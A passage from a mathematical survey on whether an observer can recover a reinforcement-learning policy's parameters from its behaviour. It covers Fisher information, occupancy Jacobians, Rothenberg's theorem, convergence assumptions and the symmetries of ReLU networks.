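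In another experiment by Metelli and colleagues, an agent plays minigolf, choosing the force of each putt using polynomial features of the distance to the hole and the friction of the green. If an observer recorded such an agent only on greens with the same friction, a friction feature would be constant, and the observer could not separate its weight from the weight of any other constant feature.

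If the developers train $\Sigma$ as well, the observer can calculate it from the spread of actions in any one visited state, so the condition for $W$ stays the same. The parameters behind $\Sigma$ might still be ambiguous. A program could store a matrix $L$ with $\Sigma = LL^{\mathsf T}$, and replacing $L$ with $LQ$ for any rotation $Q$ would give the same covariance. Requiring $L$ to be lower triangular with a positive diagonal makes it unique. For one-dimensional actions whose noise varies with the state, the logarithm of the standard deviation might be $v\cdot\phi(s)$, and $v$ is then identifiable under the same condition as $W$.

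### The general form

Log-linear policies and Gaussian policies with fixed covariance both belong to the exponential family. Its policies have the form

$$\pi_\theta(a \mid s) = h(a)\,\exp\bigl(\theta\cdot t(s,a) - A(\theta,s)\bigr),$$

where the vector $t(s,a)$ is called the sufficient statistic and $A(\theta,s)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. For a log-linear policy, $t(s,a)$ is the feature vector $\phi(s,a)$. For the Gaussian policy, it consists of all products of an entry of $\Sigma^{-1}a$ with an entry of $\phi(s)$.

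Changing $\theta$ to $\theta+\delta$ adds $\delta\cdot t(s,a)$ to the exponent. This changes the action probabilities in a state unless the added term is the same for all actions there, in which case the normalising term $A$ cancels it. The parameters are therefore identifiable if and only if no nonzero $\delta$ makes $\delta\cdot t(s,a)$ the same for all actions in every visited state, which is equivalent to the Fisher information matrix being invertible.

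*Likelihood Inference in Exponential Families and Directions of Recession* (Geyer, 2009) defines a direction of constancy as one in which the parameters can move without changing the distribution. A family without such directions is minimal. Geyer's first theorem shows that if moving one parameter vector some distance in a direction leaves the distribution unchanged, then so does moving any parameter vector any distance in that direction. This is why local and global identifiability coincide for these policies. A policy has one distribution per state, so its directions of constancy are those that all visited states share. In the example with two features, state 1 has the direction $(0,1)$ and state 2 has $(1,-1)$. The two states share no direction of constancy, so the policy is identifiable even though neither state's family is minimal.

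Geyer calls directions of constancy "at worst, merely a computational nuisance", because all the best-fitting parameter vectors give the same distribution. That is reasonable for a statistician who wants the distribution, but less reassuring for someone who wants the parameters themselves or wants to predict behaviour in states the agent has not visited.

These results depend on the scores being linear in $\theta$. Ying and colleagues allow the scores of a softmax policy to be any smooth function of the parameters, such as a neural network. The action probabilities still determine the differences between scores, but many parameter vectors may produce the same differences.

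### What greedy and deterministic policies hide

A greedy agent always takes the action with the highest score, so an observer can't calculate probability ratios and learns only which action scored highest in each visited state. Gopalan and Thoppe (2022), in *Demystifying Approximate Value-based RL with ε-greedy Exploration*, call the set of all parameter vectors with the same greedy policy a greedy region. With linear scores, each greedy region is a cone, because multiplying $\theta$ by a positive number doesn't change the order of the scores. A finite decision process has finitely many deterministic policies, so finitely many of these cones fill the parameter space.

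Suppose the agent on the two-state machine has the features $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$ and switches whenever its score is positive. If $\theta_1$ is negative, the agent never leaves state 1, and the observer learns only that $\theta$ lies in that half of the plane. If $\theta_1$ is positive, the agent reaches state 2, where its action shows the sign of $\theta_1+\theta_2$. $\theta$ then lies in a wedge of 135 degrees if the agent switches back and 45 degrees if it stays. The set of visited states depends on the parameters here, unlike with a softmax policy.

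More states can narrow the cone. If the states form a continuum, the observer may be able to locate the boundary where the agent changes its action, which can determine the direction of $\theta$ exactly. The length of $\theta$ remains unknown.

Adding randomness doesn't necessarily help recover the parameters, because recovery depends on whether behaviour changes when the parameters change slightly. An ε-greedy agent takes a random action with probability ε and the highest-scoring one otherwise. It visits every reachable state, but its action probabilities depend only on which action has the highest score, so they still narrow the parameters to a cone at best. A deterministic policy with continuous actions, however, can reveal all its parameters. If a robot's action is exactly $W\phi(s)$, the observer can solve for $W$ as before.

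Training can bring a softmax policy arbitrarily close to a deterministic one, but only as some parameters grow towards infinity (Ding, Zhang and Lavaei, 2022, *On the Global Optimum Convergence of Momentum-based Policy Gradient*). Geyer gives an example from logistic regression, which has the same form as a softmax policy with two actions. The outcome is 1 when $x$ is from 13 to 23 and 0 for all other whole numbers from 1 to 30, and the score is a quadratic function of $x$. No finite coefficients reproduce this pattern. Increasingly large multiples of $-587+72x-2x^2$ approach it, but so do multiples of any other quadratic that is positive from 13 to 23 and negative at the remaining values. *On the Geometry of Discrete Exponential Families* (2009) gives a general version of this result, in which each limiting distribution corresponds to a cone of directions.

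An agent is often nearly deterministic in some states but random in others, and the random states still provide usable equations. Developers may also add a penalty that keeps the policy random. Ding and colleagues analyse a penalty that grows without limit as any action's probability approaches zero. Another common penalty, on departures from a reference model, gives an optimal policy that assigns a positive probability to every response the reference model can produce, though that probability may be too small to measure. Huang and colleagues construct a problem in which, even with this penalty, a basic training algorithm makes the best response exponentially rare partway through training.

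### Temperature and the scale of the weights

Many softmax policies divide their scores by a temperature $T$ before converting them into probabilities. A lower temperature makes the agent favour high-scoring actions more strongly. The probabilities depend only on $\theta/T$, so doubling both the weights $\theta$ and the temperature leaves them unchanged. If the features span the space, an observer who knows the temperature can recover $\theta$. Without the temperature, they can recover only the direction of $\theta$ and the ratio of its length to $T$.

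For example, an agent on the two-state machine with $p_1 = 0.6$ and $p_2 = 0.8$ has odds of switching of 1.5 to 1 in state 1 and 4 to 1 in state 2. Halving the temperature squares the odds to 2.25 and 16, which raises the probabilities to about 0.69 and 0.94. Doubling every weight has the same effect, so an auditor who notices this change can't tell whether the operator adjusted the temperature or replaced the weights. But if the log-odds had changed by different factors in the two states, a change of temperature could not fully explain the difference.

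Recordings at two unknown temperatures don't resolve the ambiguity either. If the weights stayed the same, comparing the recordings gives the ratio of the temperatures but not their values. Gaussian policies with a separate covariance don't have this problem, because the weights determine the average action and the covariance determines the spread around it.

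## The rank of the Jacobian as the test of local recoverability

The feature-spanning condition determines whether the parameters can be recovered when the policy's scores are linear in $\theta$. For other policies, the standard method is to linearize the map from parameters to occupancy measure around a given $\theta$ and check the rank of the resulting matrix, the occupancy Jacobian $D_\theta$. This matrix has one row per state-action pair and one column per parameter, and each entry is the derivative of that pair's occupancy with respect to that parameter. If the rank of $D_\theta$ is lower than the number of parameters, the parameters can move in some direction without changing the occupancy measure to first order.

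### Differentiating the occupancy measure

To contribute to the pair $(s,a)$, a run has to be in state $s$ and then choose $a$. The occupancy measure therefore satisfies

$$d_\theta(s,a) = \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\Bigl[(1-\gamma)\,\mu(s) + \gamma \sum_{s',a'} P(s \mid s',a')\,d_\theta(s',a')\Bigr],$$

where the square bracket is the state occupancy $d_\theta(s)$. The product rule gives the derivative with respect to the parameter $\theta_i$:

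$$\partial_i d_\theta(s,a) = d_\theta(s)\,\partial_i \pi_\theta(a \mid s) + \gamma\,\pi_\theta(a \mid s)\sum_{s',a'} P(s \mid s',a')\,\partial_i d_\theta(s',a').$$

Let $P_\theta$ be the matrix of probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)\,\pi_\theta(a' \mid s')$ that the pair $(s',a')$ follows the pair $(s,a)$. The last term is then $\gamma P_\theta^{\mathsf T}$ applied to $\partial_i d_\theta$. Moving it to the left-hand side and inverting gives a formula that Müller and Montúfar prove by a slightly different route:

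$$\partial_i d_\theta = (I - \gamma P_\theta^{\mathsf T})^{-1}\, b_i, \qquad b_i(s,a) = d_\theta(s)\,\partial_i \pi_\theta(a \mid s).$$

The vector $b_i$ is the change that would occur if the agent chose its actions differently but still visited each state as often as before. The inverse matrix equals $I + \gamma P_\theta^{\mathsf T} + \gamma^2 (P_\theta^{\mathsf T})^2 + \dots$. The terms after $I$ add the effects of this change one step later, two steps later and so on. The sum converges because $\gamma$ is below one, so the inverse always exists.

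Because an invertible matrix maps only the zero vector to zero, moving the parameters in a given direction has no first-order effect on the occupancy measure exactly when it has no first-order effect on any action probability in a visited state. The environment therefore affects the rank only through which states the agent visits. The action probabilities in each state sum to one, so the rank is at most $k(|A|-1)$ when the agent visits $k$ states. The earlier limit for log-linear policies thus extends to every differentiable policy.

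On the two-state machine, the flow equations determine the two "stay" entries from the two "switch" entries, so differentiating the "switch" entries is enough. The table shows the derivatives of these entries with respect to the switching probabilities at $p_1 = p_2 = 0.5$.

| | Derivative in $p_1$ | Derivative in $p_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| (1, switch) | 0.5625 | 0.0625 |
| (2, switch) | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |

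The first entry is less than 0.75, the occupancy of state 1, because an agent that switches more often in state 1 also spends less time there. The entry to its right is positive because an agent that switches more often in state 2 returns to state 1 sooner and has more chances to switch there. If changing the policy did not change how often the agent visits each state, these entries would be 0.75 and zero.

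The determinant of this matrix is $p_1(1+p_2)/(1+p_1+p_2)^3$, which is about 0.094 here. It is zero only at $p_1 = 0$, where the agent never visits state 2. At $p_1 = 0.01$ and $p_2 = 0.5$ it is positive but about 20 times smaller.

### The Fisher information matrix has the same null space

Calculating the occupancy Jacobian requires the transition probabilities. The Fisher information matrix of the policy does not, because one can estimate it by averaging over recorded states and actions:

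$$F(\theta) = \sum_{s,a} d_\theta(s,a)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)^{\mathsf T}.$$

For any direction $v$, the number $v^{\mathsf T}F(\theta)\,v$ is the average of $(v\cdot\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a \mid s))^2$ over the occupancy measure. This average is zero only if every square with positive weight is zero. If the policy gives every action a positive probability, all actions in visited states have positive weight. Since $\nabla\pi_\theta = \pi_\theta\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta$, the average is then zero exactly when moving $\theta$ along $v$ has no first-order effect on any action probability in a visited state. The occupancy Jacobian has the same null space, so it has the same rank as $F(\theta)$.

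Take the machine with policy features $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$ at $\theta = 0$, where both switching probabilities are 0.5. With two actions, each state contributes $d(s)\,p_s(1-p_s)\,\phi(s)\phi(s)^{\mathsf T}$ to the Fisher matrix, which gives

$$F(0) = \begin{pmatrix} 0.25 & 0.0625 \\ 0.0625 & 0.0625 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The Jacobian has rank two, as the feature-spanning condition predicts. The entry for $\theta_2$ is smaller than the entry for $\theta_1$ because $\theta_2$ affects only the agent's choices in state 2, where the agent spends a quarter of its time.

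An observer who knows the transition probabilities can also learn from how often the agent visits each state. The relevant matrix is then the information matrix of the occupancy measure itself, which has $\nabla\log d_\theta(s,a)$ in place of $\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$. The logarithm of $d_\theta(s,a)$ is the sum of $\log d_\theta(s)$ and $\log\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, and the cross terms average to zero, so this matrix is

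$$G(\theta) = F(\theta) + \sum_s d_\theta(s)\,\nabla\log d_\theta(s)\,\nabla\log d_\theta(s)^{\mathsf T}.$$

Müller and Montúfar recount in their work on natural policy gradients that Kakade proposed using $F$ to measure the size of a policy update in training algorithms, and that Morimura and colleagues later proposed $G$.

In the example,

$$G(0) \approx \begin{pmatrix} 0.271 & 0.052 \\ 0.052 & 0.068 \end{pmatrix}.$$

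Its diagonal entries are about 8 per cent larger than those of $F(0)$, so state frequencies make the observer's estimates somewhat more precise. But they add no Fisher information along a direction $v$ with $F(\theta)\,v = 0$, because moving along $v$ has no first-order effect on the occupancy measure and hence none on the state occupancies, which are sums of its entries. Knowing the environment therefore does not make up for a policy's Fisher matrix lacking full rank.

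### Rothenberg's theorem

Full rank guarantees local identifiability. When $\theta$ changes by a small amount $v$, the occupancy measure changes by $D_\theta v$ plus a remainder that shrinks faster than $v$. If $D_\theta$ has full rank, the length of $D_\theta v$ is at least some positive constant times the length of $v$. For small enough nonzero $v$, the remainder is too small to cancel $D_\theta v$, so no other parameter vector near $\theta$ has the same occupancy measure.

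The converse needs an extra condition, that the information matrix has the same rank throughout some neighbourhood of the parameter vector. A parameter vector that meets this condition is called a regular point. Rothenberg's 1971 theorem states that a regular point is locally identifiable if and only if its information matrix is invertible. The theorem assumes that the allowed parameter vectors form an open set, that the same observations are possible under all of them, and that the probabilities and their logarithms have continuous derivatives. It also assumes that the information matrix exists and varies continuously with the parameters.

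A softmax policy with smooth scores on a finite decision process meets these assumptions. A greedy policy does not, because its action probabilities jump as the parameters change. The two-state machine also fails to meet them if $p_1$ may equal zero, because state 2 cannot be observed when $p_1 = 0$.

Suppose there are $n$ parameters and the Jacobian has constant rank $r < n$ near $\theta$. Then some curve through $\theta$ always runs in a null direction. The occupancy measure stays the same along this curve, so $\theta$ is not locally identifiable. The parameter vectors near $\theta$ with the same occupancy measure as $\theta$ form a smooth surface of $n-r$ dimensions. In the earlier example with three features, $n-r$ is one and the surface is a line.

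The rank can also drop at an isolated point, and the drop then doesn't show whether the parameter can be recovered there. Suppose the agent on the two-state machine switches with probability $\sigma(\theta^3)$ in both states. The derivative of $\theta^3$ is zero at $\theta = 0$, so the occupancy Jacobian and the Fisher matrix both vanish there. But different values of $\theta$ give different switching probabilities, so behaviour determines $\theta$ everywhere, including at zero. Rothenberg's theorem doesn't apply at zero because the rank is one everywhere else. Estimating $\theta$ near zero would still be very hard, since raising it from 0 to 0.1 changes the switching probability by only 0.00025.

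A drop in rank can also reflect a real failure of local recoverability. In the earlier example with switching probabilities $\sigma(\theta_1)$ and $\sigma(\theta_1\theta_2)$, the rank is two except on the line $\theta_1 = 0$, where it is one. Points on this line are irregular, like $\theta = 0$ in the cubic example, but here behaviour doesn't determine $\theta_2$. An observer who finds a low rank should therefore calculate the rank at nearby points as well. If it is higher there, a separate argument is needed to decide whether the parameters are locally recoverable.

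Even full rank at every point does not imply global identifiability. For example, a policy with a single parameter $\theta$, where $p_1 = 0.5 + 0.3\cos\theta$ and $p_2 = 0.5 + 0.3\sin\theta$, moves around a circle at constant speed as $\theta$ grows. Its Jacobian therefore has rank one everywhere, which is full rank, yet $\theta$ and $\theta + 2\pi$ give the same policy. The Jacobian describes only how the policy changes near a given parameter vector, so it cannot rule out a distant one with the same behaviour. For log-linear policies, full rank does imply global identifiability, because the parameter vectors that give the same policy form an affine subspace. This does not hold for neural networks, since swapping two hidden neurons leaves the policy unchanged but usually moves the parameters a long way. The rank of a neural network's Jacobian is closely related to its functional dimension.

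The rank test also requires a value of $\theta$ at which to calculate the matrices. A developer can use the trained parameters. An outsider who has fitted a model to the behaviour can use the fitted parameters to learn whether other solutions exist close to that fit.

### What policy gradients reveal

Developers routinely calculate something very close to the occupancy Jacobian. Many training algorithms estimate the policy gradient, the derivative of expected reward with respect to the parameters, and move the parameters in that direction. In the sum $\sum_{s,a} d_\theta(s,a)\,r(s,a)$ that gives the expected reward, only $d_\theta$ depends on $\theta$, so the policy gradient for the reward $r$ is

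$$D_\theta^{\mathsf T}\, r.$$

Inserting the formula for $D_\theta$ and letting the inverse matrix act on the reward instead gives the policy gradient theorem, as Müller and Montúfar show. The component for $\theta_i$ is

$$\sum_s d_\theta(s)\sum_a \partial_i\pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,Q_\theta(s,a), \qquad Q_\theta = (I-\gamma P_\theta)^{-1} r,$$

where $Q_\theta(s,a)$ is the expected discounted reward from the pair $(s,a)$ onwards.

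If the reward is one for a single state-action pair and zero elsewhere, the policy gradient is that pair's row of the occupancy Jacobian. The gradients for any set of rewards that spans the reward space therefore determine the whole matrix and its rank. Developers can estimate these gradients from runs of the agent without knowing the transition probabilities. An outsider cannot estimate them from recorded behaviour alone, because the estimators use $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$.

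In the two-state example at $\theta = 0$, the gradient is about $(0.156, 0.016)$ for a reward on (1, switch) and about $(0.094, 0.047)$ for a reward on (2, switch). Neither is a multiple of the other, so these two gradients are enough to show that the Jacobian has rank two.

Some rewards give no information about the policy's parameters. Each flow equation fixes a weighted sum of occupancies at the same value under every policy. If we take its weights as a reward, the expected reward is constant and the policy gradient is zero. For example, suppose the agent on the two-state machine receives $-1/2$ for switching in state 1, $1/2$ for staying in state 2 and $1$ for switching in state 2. The second flow equation implies that its expected reward is zero under every policy. There is one independent reward of this kind per state, which leaves $|S|(|A|-1)$ independent rewards that can contribute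 to the rank.

An observer may know even less than the occupancy measure. A fleet operator's public report, for instance, might give only average speed, energy use and number of stops. Treat each of these quantities as a reward feature $\psi_j(s,a)$, so that the observer knows its expected discounted value. The derivatives of these values with respect to $\theta$ form the policy-gradient Jacobian

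$$D_\theta^{\mathsf T}\,\Psi,$$

where the columns of $\Psi$ are the reward features. Each column of the product is the policy gradient for one feature.

The same reasoning applies to this matrix as to the occupancy Jacobian. If the matrix's rank equals the number of parameters, the feature expectations determine $\theta$ locally, and at regular points this condition is also necessary. The observer therefore needs at least as many reward features as parameters, so a large network can't be recovered from a few summary statistics.

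Suppose an observer of the two-state machine knows only the share of time the agent spends in state 2. At $\theta = 0$, the gradient of this share is about $(0.063, -0.031)$. Moving the parameters in the direction $(1,2)$ leaves the share unchanged to first order, so the share alone does not determine both parameters. If the observer also knows how often the agent switches overall, the Jacobian has a second row, $(0.25, 0.063)$. The two rows are linearly independent, so the Jacobian has rank 2 and the parameters are locally identifiable. The Jacobian is also useful for inferring an agent's reward from its trained policy, where the unknowns are the reward weights.

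### Fisher matrices of common policies

The Fisher matrix of a linear Gaussian policy depends on how the state features vary between states. For a one-dimensional action with mean $w\cdot\phi(s)$ and fixed variance $\sigma^2$, the gradient of the log-probability is $(a - w\cdot\phi(s))\,\phi(s)/\sigma^2$. Averaging its outer product over actions and then over states gives

$$F = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_s d_\theta(s)\,\phi(s)\phi(s)^{\mathsf T}.$$

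The sum is the second-moment matrix of the features. It is invertible if and only if the feature vectors of visited states span the parameter space, so the algebraic condition from the previous section becomes a condition on averages. *Variance-Reduced Policy Gradient is Nearly Minimax-Optimal* (Cesani, Papini and Restelli, 2026) accordingly requires linearly independent features and a state distribution with rich enough coverage.

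This matrix is a second moment, not a covariance, which would subtract the average feature vector first. A constant feature has zero variance, but its weight is still identifiable because it shifts every action by the same amount.

*An Improved Analysis of (Variance-Reduced) Policy Gradient and Natural Policy Gradient Methods* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gives a much stricter condition for Gaussian policies, requiring the Fisher matrix to be invertible in each state separately. A single state reveals only one mean action, so the policy can have no more parameters than its actions have dimensions. For a robot arm with seven motors, the policy could have at most seven parameters. The condition is sufficient but far from necessary, because different states can reveal different directions in parameter space. The minigolf agent from the previous section, which uses several features to choose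 a single number, fails this condition even if its second-moment matrix is invertible.

For a log-linear softmax policy, the gradient of the log-probability is $\phi(s,a)$ minus the average feature vector in that state. The Fisher matrix is therefore

$$F(\theta) = \sum_s d_\theta(s)\,\mathrm{Cov}_{a\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s)}\bigl[\phi(s,a)\bigr].$$

Here we do have to subtract the average feature vector in each state, because adding the same amount to every action's score in a state doesn't change the policy. The relevant matrix is the second moment of the centred features, which is invertible exactly when the feature differences between actions in visited states span the parameter space.

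Ni and Kamgarpour (2025), in *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes*, prove that for tabular softmax policies, which have $|S||A|$ parameters, the rank is at most $|S|(|A|-1)$. In a later proof they write that the gradients of the log-probabilities span the same space as the features. This is not true in general, because the features of a tabular policy span all $|S||A|$ dimensions, which would make the rank full. The statement is correct if "features" is replaced with "feature differences".

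As a policy becomes deterministic, its Fisher matrix grows if the policy is Gaussian and shrinks towards zero if it is softmax. Halving the standard deviation of a Gaussian policy quadruples the matrix for the same state occupancies, because less noise makes the mean action easier to measure. On the two-state machine, the smallest eigenvalue of the softmax policy's Fisher matrix is about 0.044 at $\theta = (0,0)$. At $\theta = (6,0)$, where the agent switches with probability 0.9975 in both states, the smallest eigenvalue is about 0.0005, roughly 90 times smaller. The matrix is still invertible, so $\theta$ remains identifiable in principle.

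### Is a non-degenerate Fisher matrix a mild assumption?

Researchers who prove that policy-gradient training finds good policies often assume more than an invertible Fisher matrix at each $\theta$. They assume Fisher non-degeneracy, which means that a single constant $\mu_F > 0$ satisfies

$$v^{\mathsf T}F(\theta)\,v \;\ge\; \mu_F\,\lVert v\rVert^2 \quad \text{for all } \theta \text{ and } v.$$

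This implies that every parameter vector is locally identifiable, with the same minimum margin everywhere.

One reason for the assumption is that the natural policy gradient multiplies the ordinary gradient by the inverse of the Fisher matrix, so the update can become very large if an eigenvalue of that matrix is close to zero. The assumption also limits how far a policy can be from optimal when its gradient is small. In the version by Cesani and colleagues, the shortfall in expected reward is at most an approximation error plus $C_1/\mu_F$ times the length of the gradient, where $C_1$ bounds the length of $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$. Their bound on the number of training runs is proportional to $1/\mu_F^3$.

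Liu and colleagues call the assumption "not very restrictive". They point out that similar assumptions about matrices that rescale gradients are common in optimisation theory, that Kakade's original work on natural policy gradients assumed a positive definite Fisher matrix, and that regular statistical models have one. But the Fisher matrix can be positive definite at every $\theta$ without its eigenvalues sharing a positive lower bound, because the smallest eigenvalue can approach zero as $\theta$ changes. Their main example, the Gaussian policy, avoids this problem under the strict condition on each state, since its Fisher matrix in a given state does not depend on $\theta$.

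Ding and colleagues adopt the assumption for one of their two main results but treat softmax policies separately, because softmax policies violate it when they are nearly deterministic. Ni and Kamgarpour show that tabular softmax policies violate the assumption at every $\theta$, since their Fisher matrix always has zero eigenvalues. They therefore use a relaxed version that requires a lower bound only for the nonzero eigenvalues. The relaxed version also fails near determinism. If every state has an action with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, the eigenvalues of the tabular Fisher matrix sum to at most $4\varepsilon + 4\varepsilon^2$. A similar bound holds for log-linear policies and softmax policies with neural-network scores if the gradients of the scores are bounded.

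The same theorems usually also assume the bound $C_1$ on the length of $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$, and together the two assumptions exclude the two most common kinds of policy. Softmax policies with bounded features satisfy the bound but violate Fisher non-degeneracy. Gaussian policies can satisfy Fisher non-degeneracy but, as Ding and colleagues acknowledge, not the bound, because the gradient grows without limit as the action moves away from the mean. Ni and Kamgarpour mention that Cauchy policies, whose noise has much heavier tails, meet both requirements.

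Ni and Kamgarpour's suggested remedy for softmax policies is to restrict the parameters to a compact (closed and bounded) set, so that no action probability can approach zero. This works for log-linear policies because their Fisher matrix has the same null space everywhere, so its smallest nonzero eigenvalue has a positive minimum on the set. It can fail when the scores are nonlinear in the parameters. For example, suppose the agent switches with probability $p = \sigma(\theta^3)$, where $\theta$ lies between −1 and 1. Neither action's probability gets close to zero, but the Fisher information is $9\theta^4\,p(1-p)$, which approaches zero as $\theta$ does.

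Restricting the parameters can also invalidate another step of the proof. Cesani and colleagues note that if an algorithm projects each update back into an allowed set, the projection can remove part of the gradient, and Fisher non-degeneracy then no longer gives the guarantee they need. They assume non-degeneracy only for unrestricted parameters and agree that softmax policies cannot satisfy it globally without constraints or regularisation.

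The assumption is therefore not mild for softmax policies, but an observer may still be able to recover their parameters when it fails. Recovery needs the matrix to be invertible at the parameters in question, and a log-linear policy meets this condition whenever its feature differences span the space. Without a uniform bound, however, the amount of data needed can be arbitrarily large, and training tends to push softmax policies towards the region where recovery needs the most data.

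### Hidden convexity and the local-bijection assumption

Another group of convergence proofs more directly assumes something about the occupancy Jacobian. Expected reward can be a complicated function of $\theta$, with many points where the gradient vanishes, but it is linear in the occupancy measure. Researchers call this hidden convexity. To use it, they have to translate a small step in the space of occupancy measures into a small step in parameter space.

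Let $d^*$ be an optimal occupancy measure and $R^*$ its expected reward, and let $R(\theta)$ be the expected reward of the current policy. Move a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of the way from $d_\theta$ to $d^*$ in a straight line. Because reward is linear in the occupancy measure, this raises it by $\varepsilon\,(R^*-R(\theta))$. Now suppose that some parameter vector produces the new occupancy measure and that its distance from $\theta$ is at most $\ell$ times the distance between the two occupancy measures. Dividing the improvement by the length of the parameter step shows that

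$$\lVert\nabla R(\theta)\rVert \;\ge\; \frac{R^*-R(\theta)}{\ell\,\lVert d^*-d_\theta\rVert}.$$

The gradient can then be zero only at an optimal policy, so gradient ascent cannot get stuck at a suboptimal one. The argument also works if the objective is a concave function of the occupancy measure, such as a reward for visiting many different states.

Zhang and colleagues (2021) guaranteed that the parameter step exists by assuming that the map from parameters to occupancy measures is locally one-to-one, with an inverse that satisfies the bound $\ell$ everywhere. Ying and colleagues make the same kind of assumption, as do Barakat and colleagues. This amounts to assuming that the parameters are locally identifiable, so these convergence results are not evidence that they are.

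The condition holds if the parameters are the action probabilities and every state has a positive starting probability, because the bound by Ying and colleagues on recovering a policy from its occupancy measure then provides a suitable $\ell$. A tabular softmax policy with all its scores free never satisfies the condition, because different scores can give the same policy. Setting one score per state to zero makes the map one-to-one when the agent visits every state, but there is still no common $\ell$. With two actions, the remaining score changes by $1/(p(1-p))$ per unit change in the probability $p$ of an action. This rate is 4 at $p = 0.5$ and about 101 at $p = 0.99$, and it grows without limit as $p$ approaches 0 or 1.

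If the agent visits every state, the possible occupancy measures have $|S|(|A|-1)$ dimensions. If the policy has more parameters than that, a smooth map from parameters to occupancy measures cannot be one-to-one, even locally. With fewer parameters, the map can be one-to-one, but the occupancy measures that the policy can produce then usually form a curved surface, and a straight line towards the optimum immediately leaves that surface.

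The convergence argument requires only one suitable parameter vector near $\theta$ for each small step, so the map need not be one-to-one. This is close to the regularity condition of Müller and Montúfar, which tabular softmax satisfies despite its redundant scores. They prove that natural policy gradient methods converge under this condition, using a pseudo-inverse where the matrix is not invertible.

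Optimisation and identification therefore require different conditions on the rank of the occupancy Jacobian. Reaching every nearby policy requires a rank of $|S|(|A|-1)$ when the agent visits every state, while recovering the parameters requires a rank equal to their number. Adding parameters can help meet the first condition but makes the second harder to meet.

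## Policies that are neural networks

When a neural network computes the scores of a softmax policy, an observer who knows the occupancy measure can still calculate the differences between scores in every visited state. Recovering the weights from these differences is harder than with fixed features. The scores are no longer linear in the parameters, because each layer multiplies the signal by its own weights, and different weights can have the same product.

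### Permutations, rescalings and sign flips

Suppose the state is a single number $x$ and the agent can stay or switch. It switches with probability $\sigma(f(x))$, where a network with two hidden neurons computes

$$f(x) = v_1\,[w_1x+b_1]_+ + v_2\,[w_2x+b_2]_+ + c.$$

The ReLU function $[z]_+$ equals $z$ if $z$ is positive and zero otherwise. Each hidden neuron has an incoming weight $w$, a bias $b$ and an outgoing weight $v$, so with the output bias $c$ there are seven parameters. As an example, take

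$$f(x) = 3\,[x]_+ - 2\,[x-1]_+.$$

Swapping the two neurons, together with their weights, only reverses the order of the terms in the sum. A layer of $m$ neurons has $m!$ orderings, and each usually gives a different parameter vector but the same behaviour.

ReLU neurons also permit rescaling. Since $[\lambda z]_+ = \lambda\,[z]_+$ for every positive $\lambda$, we can double a neuron's incoming weight and bias and halve its outgoing weight without changing the function. In the example, $3\,[x]_+$ becomes $1.5\,[2x]_+$. The factor can be any positive number, so every hidden neuron adds a direction in which the parameters can move without changing the policy. The raw parameters of a ReLU network are therefore never locally identifiable. A convention can remove this freedom, much as a reference action does for softmax scores. For example, we can require each neuron's incoming weights to have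 length one.

The hyperbolic tangent, a smooth alternative to ReLU that rises from −1 to 1, does not permit rescaling, because $\tanh(2x)$ is not twice $\tanh(x)$. But $\tanh(-z) = -\tanh(z)$, so flipping the signs of a neuron's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weight leaves the network's output unchanged. For example, $3\tanh(x) = -3\tanh(-x)$. With sign flips and reorderings, a layer of $m$ tanh neurons has $2^m\,m!$ equivalent versions. Because this number is finite, these symmetries do not prevent local identifiability.

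*Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues, 2026) reports that identifiability up to such symmetries has been proved for sigmoid, tanh and certain polynomial activations, but that there are only partial results for ReLU. The proofs exclude networks whose function a smaller network could compute. For instance, if two tanh neurons have the same incoming weights and bias, only the sum of their outgoing weights affects the function. For deep tanh networks, the function also determines the number of layers and neurons under a few generic conditions, an earlier result recounted in *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (Bona-Pellissier, Bachoc and Malgouyres, 2023).

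### Functional dimension

The behaviour of a ReLU network can determine at most as many dimensions as the number of parameters minus the number of hidden neurons. At some parameter vectors, it determines fewer. *Functional Dimension of Feedforward ReLU Neural Networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and colleagues, 2022) therefore defines a functional dimension at each parameter vector. For any finite set of inputs, the derivatives of the network's outputs on all those inputs with respect to the parameters form a matrix. The functional dimension is the highest rank this matrix can have for any such set.

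The relevant outputs of a policy network are the score differences between actions. These differences and the action probabilities determine each other smoothly, so the occupancy Jacobian has the same rank as the matrix of derivatives of the score differences with respect to the parameters, evaluated at the visited states. The functional dimension is therefore the highest rank the occupancy Jacobian could reach if the agent visited every possible input.

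Grigsby and colleagues show how much the functional dimension can vary, using a network with one input, two hidden neurons and one output, where a ReLU is also applied to the output. The network has seven parameters. In one region of parameter space, its graph is flat, then bends upwards, then bends again. Two bend points, two slopes and the initial level describe this graph, so the functional dimension is 5, which is the number of parameters minus the two rescalings. In another region, the first hidden neuron is active only where the final ReLU sets the output to zero. The graph then has one bend and one slope after it, so the functional dimension is 2, and a 5-dimensional family of parameter vectors computes the same function.

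### Hidden symmetries

Hidden symmetries are changes to a network's parameters that preserve its function but don't consist of permutations and rescalings. *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick, 2023) describes four ways they arise.

A neuron may be off for every input. Neurons after the first hidden layer receive only non-negative numbers, so one with negative incoming weights and a negative bias never turns on, and small changes to its weights have no effect. Two neurons in consecutive layers may never be on at the same time, so the weight between them has no effect. A later layer may also be off whenever certain earlier neurons are on, which removes their contribution to the output. The outputs of a layer may also all lie in a flat subset of lower dimension, such as a plane in three-dimensional space. Changing the weights of a neuron in the next layer in the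 direction perpendicular to the plane then adds the same constant for every input, which a change in the neuron's bias can cancel.

The first situation persists under small changes to the weights, so in any ReLU network with at least two hidden layers, parameters with hidden symmetries fill a region of positive volume.

To estimate how common hidden symmetries are, Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick drew 5,000 random parameter vectors for each of several architectures from a standard initialization distribution. They calculated the rank at many random inputs. The table shows the share of networks that reached the maximum functional dimension when the input dimension equaled the width of each hidden layer.

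| Hidden layers | Width 5 | Width 10 | Width 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 48% | 66% |
| 5 | 1% | 3% | 5% |

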